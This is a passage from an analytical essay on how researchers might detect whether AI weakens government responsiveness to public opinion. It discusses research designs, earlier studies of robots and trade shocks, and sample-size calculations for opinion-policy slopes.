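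Exposed places have more graduates and remote workers than others, and these differences matter for politics. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found shrank when they accounted for education. A comparison of places also can't detect effects of AI on the whole country at once. If Congress became less responsive to everybody because the federal government got its revenue from AI profits, exposed and unexposed towns would be affected equally and the estimated effect would be zero.

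Synthetic control compares a place affected by a change with a weighted average of places that weren't affected. This won't work for comparing whole countries, because AI arrived nearly everywhere within months. It could work for more localized changes, such as one state handing its benefit decisions to software while similar states kept caseworkers.

Checks on outcomes that AI could not have affected take less work. The simplest is to see whether responsiveness was already falling faster between 2010 and 2019 in the places with high AI exposure. If it was, AI can't have caused that difference, and whatever did may still be having an effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a similar check when they compare young and experienced workers in the same occupation. High interest rates should hurt both groups, so a decline only among the young needs another explanation.

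The order in which the measures change is another clue, since under the fiscal-dependence view responsiveness should weaken last. Researchers would have to order the changes by when they happened, not when the data came out, because the delays differ. The labor share for a quarter is published about five weeks after the quarter ends, final tax figures take about a year and a half, and researchers who follow Gilens wait four years to see whether a proposal passed.

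Expectations could change the order of events. A finance minister who was sure that AI profits would soon fill the treasury might stop courting taxpayers while their taxes still funded the government. Responsiveness would then fall before the government's reliance on taxpayers did, which would look like evidence against the theory even if the theory were right. Supporters could use this to explain away almost any order of events unless they had said beforehand how far ahead governments look.

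Registering predictions before the data arrive deals with that problem and keeps researchers from picking a convenient method afterward. For example, they might usefully predict that by the end of 2034, the slope between opinion and state law will have fallen by at least half in the 25 states with the highest exposure in 2019, compared with the other 25. They would also predict that labor's share of income in the exposed states will have fallen at least two years earlier, and that no such gap between the two groups will appear for 2010 to 2019. They would name the polls, the model and the groups of citizens, and state that a gap of less than a quarter counts against the theory.

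### What the same designs found for robots and imports

Economists have already estimated the effects of industrial robots and Chinese imports by comparing places that were more and less exposed to them. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo predicted robot use in each US local labor market from the area's older mix of industries and how fast European firms had installed robots in each industry. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent.

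Voting patterns changed as well. Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that areas with more robots swung further toward Donald Trump in 2016. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that people in western Europe whose backgrounds made them more vulnerable to robots were more likely to support the radical right. David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues, in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), found that areas exposed to Chinese imports moved toward Republican presidential candidates. In congressional races, exposed areas with a white majority were more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed areas without a white majority moved toward liberal Democrats.

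In an earlier study, Autor, Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) estimated that government transfers rose by about $58 a person for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker. Most of the increase came from programs that pay out under existing rules, such as disability insurance and health care. But local services got worse. Leo Feler and Mine Senses, in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* (2017), found that house prices and business activity fell in exposed areas. Local governments there rely on property and sales taxes, so they had less to spend.

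A measure of labor taxes would have missed that squeeze, because the towns lost revenue through the housing market. The most important difference from an oil boom is that they lost work and revenue together, with no windfall to replace either, so their councils still needed taxpayers.

These designs have found effects on jobs, votes, revenue and benefits that most economists take seriously, but none of the studies measured whether officials paid less attention to what residents wanted. The findings on votes also make it hard to decide whether to control for which party holds power. If people lose their jobs to AI and then elect a party that redraws districts and restricts voting, party control is one of the ways in which AI weakens representation. Controlling for it would remove part of the effect under study, while leaving it in would mix AI's effect with the effect of party control that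 Grumbach found. It is sensible to report both results and treat the difference between them as the part that depends on one's theory.

Those results took years to appear. Chinese imports surged in the 2000s, but the main study of jobs came out in 2013 and the study of votes in 2020.

### How many proposals it takes

A perfect design would still need enough data. Take the simplest question, which is whether the slope $b$ between public support and adoption has fallen between two periods. The number of proposals needed in each period is roughly

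$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\;p(1-p)}{\sigma^2\,(\Delta b)^2}$$

Here $p$ is the share of proposals that pass, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of support across proposals, and $\Delta b$ is the fall that researchers want to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of that size. If 30 percent of proposals pass, $p(1-p)$ is 0.21. If support also has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so that $\sigma$ is 0.2, and $b$ falls by half, from 0.5 to 0.25, then $n$ is 2 × 7.84 × 0.21 ÷ (0.04 × 0.0625), or about 1,300 proposals in each period.

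Gilens's data contain 1,779 proposals from 22 years, or about 81 a year. At that pace it takes some 16 years to collect 1,300.

| Fall in the slope | Proposals needed in each period | Years at Gilens's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0 | About 330 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 0.25 | About 1,300 | 16 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | About 8,200 | About 100 |

If pollsters started in 2027, the last of the 1,300 proposals would come in 2042, and researchers would have to wait until 2046 to see whether it passed. If citizens lost half of this influence at the start, researchers could confirm it statistically only almost twenty years later, well after the period in which von Knebel thinks large-scale automation is most likely.

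These numbers are optimistic because the formula treats every proposal as a separate piece of evidence, but pollsters often ask five questions about the same tax bill. If proposals came in clusters of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each cluster, the requirement would rise from 1,300 to about 2,900. These sample sizes are also only enough to detect a fall, not to identify its cause. Comparing places exposed to AI with unexposed ones means estimating four slopes instead of two, which takes about 10,500 proposals in all, four times the total needed to detect a fall.

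So opinion slopes may be a poor first warning. Detecting a collapse to zero would take four years of proposals and a four-year wait, and by then people would probably have noticed that the government had stopped responding altogether.

### Getting an answer sooner

Researchers can already assemble polls and laws from before 2023, which helps a little because a larger earlier sample means the later one can be smaller. If they used all of Gilens's proposals as the baseline, they would need about 1,050 new ones, which would take 13 years to collect. Even with an unlimited baseline, they would need 660, or eight years' worth. Gilens's questions also date from 1981 to 2002, so a difference between the two samples could reflect changes in American politics that came before ChatGPT.

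Polling on more proposals would help more. A survey firm that asked about 400 a year would reach 1,300 in a little over three years. But governments consider a limited number of distinct changes at once, and after the first hundred or so the firm would be asking about variations on the same bills.

It is more efficient to choose proposals with a wider spread in support, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the standard deviation. If half of the proposals had about 20 percent support and half had about 80 percent, the standard deviation would be 30 points instead of 20, and about 590 proposals would be enough. But these proposals would not show how government responds when opinion is closely divided, as it is in most political fights.

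States offer the best chance of a faster answer, since fifty governments decide the same questions at the same time. Opinion varies less between states on one policy than it does between policies, perhaps by 5 points instead of 20. But when Matsusaka compared legislators' votes on the same law, the votes rose much more steeply with opinion, with slopes of 2.5 or more. If state laws followed opinion that closely, a halving of the slope would show up in about 840 state-policy pairs, or 17 policies in all fifty states.

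Testing whether responsiveness fell more in the 25 states most exposed to AI would take about 67 policies in each period. That is feasible, since Caughey and Warshaw's index covers 148. But states don't decide independently. They copy their neighbors, and Grumbach found that states controlled by the same party behave alike whatever their local circumstances. If the 25 exposed states acted like ten independent ones, the test would need about 170 policies. Researchers would also need a decent estimate of public opinion on each policy, even in small states like Wyoming.

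There are even more towns and counties, and many of them vote on budgets every year. But pollsters know almost nothing about opinion in most of them, and national governments make the decisions on income tax, pensions and the army, which matter most for the fiscal-dependence view.

Using AI to code the laws of fifty states, including laws from the decades before AI, would save work but would not shorten the four-year wait.

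Using software to record outcomes also adds a source of error. If the software wrongly recorded one outcome in ten, a true slope of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.4, because some popular proposals that passed would count as failures and some unpopular ones that failed would count as laws. If researchers switched from careful human coders to this software between the two periods, responsiveness would therefore appear to fall by a fifth. They can avoid this by coding both periods with the same version of the software and checking a random sample from each by hand.

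A baseline for the fifty states needs polls that ask about a fixed list of policies and record each respondent's occupation. These polls have to be taken while AI still does little of the work, because nobody can run a 2026 poll in 2035. Laws stay on the books, so they can be coded later.
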